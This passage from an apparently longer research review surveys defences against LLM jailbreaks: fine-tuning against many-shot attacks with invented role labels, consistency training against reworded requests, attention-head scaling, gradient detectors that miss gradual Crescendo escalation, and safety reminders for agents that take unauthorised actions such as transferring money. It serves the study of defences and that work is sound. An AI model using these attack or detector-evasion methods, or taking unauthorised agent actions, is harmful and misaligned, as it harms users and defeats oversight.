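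On the evidence account, a warning could be a sign that the conversation is an attack, but the formula doesn't predict how strong that sign should be. Pattern-continuing heads offer a simpler explanation, since a reminder between the last question and the answer breaks the pattern set by the demonstrations.

The two defences differed in position as well as content. All the refusals came before the demonstrations, whereas part of the warning came after the request. Position had a large effect in Chen's test, so it may account for much of the gap. A test with the 20 refusals last and the warning first would help settle this. Anil and colleagues also left open how often the warnings would make a model refuse harmless requests.

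### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery found that training can change the slope after all. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitising, in which the model's host removes the official role labels from the user's text, so an attacker has to invent labels for the fake conversation.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts with 8 to 65 demonstrations, ending in a refusal or a polite answer, and half of these used invented labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles. The table gives the slope of the negative log-likelihood of inappropriate answers. A negative slope means added demonstrations make such answers more likely.

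| Test | Untuned, invented labels | Fine-tuned, official labels | Fine-tuned, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The improvement carried over to sets 2 and 3, which did not appear in training. At the longest prompts, judges rated 0 to 4 per cent of the fine-tuned model's replies inappropriate, compared with 21 to 97 per cent for the untuned model when the attack used official labels.

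Set 1 kept a negative slope. Extending the line, the researchers estimated that the attack would begin to work at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context limit. But Kim's team ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack is possible.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 study to the invented labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The range of lengths may matter too. Their longest test had 48 demonstrations, a length already covered in training, whereas Anil's team trained on ten and tested on 30. A flat slope within the training range is weaker evidence that the model will resist several hundred demonstrations.

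Several slopes became slightly positive, meaning that more harmful demonstrations made a harmful answer less likely. Lowering the prior cannot produce this effect. In the Bayesian account, the demonstrations must have become evidence for refusing, perhaps because the model learned that a run of harmful answers signals an attack. In the competing-heads account, the refusal signal must have started to grow with the number of demonstrations.

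In a side experiment, the researchers also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful answers, hoping to sharpen the difference between the fake assistant and the real one. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour. The result fits the evidence account, since harmful answers from somebody else are weak evidence of how the assistant behaves. Liu's team found a similar difference between reckless advice in documents and the same advice in an assistant's answers.

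### Keeping the ability to learn from examples

People use demonstrations to teach a model a format, a classification scheme or a style of translation. Anil and colleagues warned that a defence against many-shot jailbreaking could damage the model's ability to learn from them.

Before settling on fine-tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery tried adding directions to the residual stream that were meant to mark text as coming from the user or the assistant. They varied the directions, layers and strength, but the change was either too weak to stop the jailbreak or also disrupted normal use of the context.

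Fine-tuning did better. To check that the model could still learn from examples, the researchers showed it strings of 16 ones and zeros, each paired with the matching words for odd and even, without instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the untuned one with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

This result is encouraging but narrow, because the training data included number-sequence puzzles to protect this ability and the test resembles them. The test does not show that the model can still pick up a tone of voice from 50 examples. In long ordinary conversations, judges preferred the untuned model's replies 52 to 59 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18 to 23 per cent. The researchers attribute this to a change of style, with fewer lists and less explanation, which a broader training set might correct.

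### Training a model to ignore rewording

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer however a user dresses up the request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used two copies of a model. The teacher, which stays fixed, reads the plain harmful request. The student reads a version reworded as a jailbreak and writes an answer. For each token t of that answer, given the tokens before it, training reduces

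δₜ = log P(token t | student, reworded request) − log P(token t | teacher, plain request)

If the student gives an agreeing first word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, δ is about 3.9, and training pushes the student away from that word. Because the student writes a new answer at each training step, the corrections apply to the mistakes it currently makes. An older method has the teacher write answers in advance and trains the student to imitate them.

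Before the defensive training, reworded requests succeeded 32 to 38 per cent of the time against three open models with up to 20 billion parameters. After it, the rate fell to at most 1 per cent on requests the models had not seen in training. The team then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded about 97 per cent of the time against undefended models and almost never against defended ones.

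The advantage over the older method is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. When the trained attacker targeted the older method, 87 per cent of attacks failed according to the abstract, 87 per cent succeeded according to the introduction, and about 5 per cent succeeded according to the results section. The older method did more harm to the model's other abilities, cutting GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy below 10 per cent on three general tests.

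Han and colleagues trained only on the output, so their success doesn't favour any account of what happens inside the model. It does suggest that a reworded request still contains enough information for a model to work out what the user is asking for. The jailbreak tests used rewritten requests, not long runs of demonstrations, and the general tests did not cover reasoning over long texts.

Extending the method to long contexts would require someone to decide which context the model should ignore. A fictional frame around a request for malware should not affect the answer, but 50 worked examples of a company's filing system should. Both are readable text that changes what the model writes next, so the training pairs will reflect the difference only if the person writing them has already identified it.

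### Turning selected heads up or down

If refusal depends on a competition between attention heads, adjusting the right heads should restore it. Deng's head steering did this with a few heads and one kind of jailbreak. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, instead let training choose the heads and decide how much to adjust them. The model's own weights stay fixed, and a small added function multiplies the output of each chosen head by

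factor = exp(ln 5 × tanh z)

Here z is a learned score that depends on the head's query at each token of the prompt. A score of zero leaves the head unchanged, and the factor always lies between 1/5 and 5. By default the method adjusts 20 per cent of the heads.

The team trained the defence on as few as 30 examples, half of them harmful, for each of five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 71 to 97 per cent, averaged over the models and nine kinds of prompt. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose only from about 9 to 10 per cent, and scores on a test of general knowledge did not fall. Against two attacks that adapted to the defended model, refusals averaged 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without the defence.

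Ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same 30 examples also raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 96 per cent. But the models gave a helpful answer to only 25 per cent of ordinary prompts, so much of that protection came from refusing most prompts, harmful or not. Judged by attack success rate alone, the two defences would look equally good.

Adjusting every head led the model to refuse 92 per cent of harmful prompts, fewer than when only a fifth of the heads were adjusted. Using a fixed factor for each chosen head across all prompts gave 83 per cent. A head's effect on refusal may change with the prompt, which would make a strict division into safety heads and continuation heads too simple. The learned function may also detect harm, changing the heads mainly when a prompt looks dangerous. The gain would then come from better detection, and the heads would be a convenient place to apply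 it.

The method adjusts attention heads only while the model reads the prompt, before the answer begins. Changing what the model takes from the prompt was therefore enough to defend against these attacks. This fits the evidence that a model settles on refusing or complying by the first few tokens of its answer.

However, the experiment is a poor test of dilution because it changes the strength of a head's output, whereas attention sharpening changes which tokens the head attends to. None of the nine kinds of prompt was a long run of demonstrations or a multi-turn conversation, so it is unknown whether the same heads would help on those prompts.

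### Detectors that weaken in conversation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and look for signs of a jailbreak. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) examines GradSafe, a detector that pairs a prompt with an agreeing reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the detector's score is the cosine similarity between a new prompt's gradient and the average for known unsafe prompts.

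To apply it to conversations, the researchers scored windows of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with windows of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when another language model wrote the harmless conversations. It fell to 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations. The threshold that wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the artificial conversations flagged 91 per cent of the real ones. Real users discuss upsetting and sensitive subjects, and some experiment with jailbreaks, so their conversations overlap with attacks much more than polite artificial ones do.

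On Llama, the detector's AUC fell as the window grew, from 0.81 with single messages to 0.76 with three and 0.74 with the whole conversation. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because harmless messages add gradients that point away from the unsafe direction. This dilution occurs in the detector's score and is not evidence that the model's attention heads lose track of a request. The pattern reversed on Qwen2.5-7B, where the whole conversation gave the best result (0.59) and single messages one of the worst (0.56), though both are close to chance.

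The detector failed to catch gradual escalation. For 149 successful Crescendo conversations, its AUC on Llama was 0.50, no better than chance, with single messages. With windows of three, the AUC fell to 0.31, meaning the detector tended to rate these attacks as less dangerous than ordinary chat. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, did even worse on the same messages.

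This failure resembles Bullwinkel's finding that an answer looks benign after a gradual conversation, but it may have a simpler cause. Both detectors read only the user's messages, and in a Crescendo conversation the harmful material usually appears in the model's replies. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model itself still recognised the harm. A detector that also read the replies would see more of the harmful material, but it could act only after the model had written some.

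### Safety reminders for agents

Jailbreak text can also stay in the context of an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety reminder would stop such an agent from taking an unauthorised action. They built 192 tasks, each in two versions. In one, the agent had the chance to act without authorisation, such as by transferring money, and in the other the matching action was allowed.

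The researchers paused eight open models just before the decisive step and continued each run twice from there. One continuation began with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work, and the other also asked the agent to consider safety and permissions. The table gives the percentage of paired runs with each result.

| Model | Unauthorised action in both runs | Safety reminder led to legitimate completion | Safety reminder spoiled an allowed task |
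|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 85.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.5 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 16.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.5 | 8.3 | 13.1 |

A low figure in the first column does not mean the safety reminder worked, because the agent may also have avoided the unauthorised action after the neutral reminder. The figures also combine runs that kept the jailbreak text with runs that replaced it with harmless text, so they measure how agents respond to a reminder, not how much the leftover jailbreak matters.

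Even so, position cannot fully explain how well a defence works. The safety reminder came just before the agent's next action, close to where a refusal or a warning helped most in chat models, yet Qwen3-14B still took the unauthorised action in most runs. The effect of a late instruction must also depend on how developers trained the model.

To see where the reminder took effect, Wang and colleagues copied the internal state at the last token from the run with the safety reminder into the neutral run, one layer at a time. They measured the change in the scores for the next token as

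effect = 1 − cos(original scores, scores after copying)

The effect was negligible in the early and middle layers and peaked at 96 to 98 per cent of the way through the network. A late peak is partly unavoidable, because the remaining layers can do little to undo a change made near the end. But copying the late state also changed the agent's next tool choice more often than copying a middle-layer state did. A late effect fits the finding by Weng's team that MLPs in the last layers turn information about harm into refusal words.

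The size of the safety reminder's effect on next-token scores was a poor guide to behaviour, and a large effect could still leave a model's actions unsafe. The effect was largest in Qwen3-14B, with a median of 0.167, and smallest in Mistral-Small-24B, at 0.005. Yet the reminder led Qwen3-14B to a legitimate result in only 0.5 per cent of runs, compared with 8.3 per cent for Mistral.
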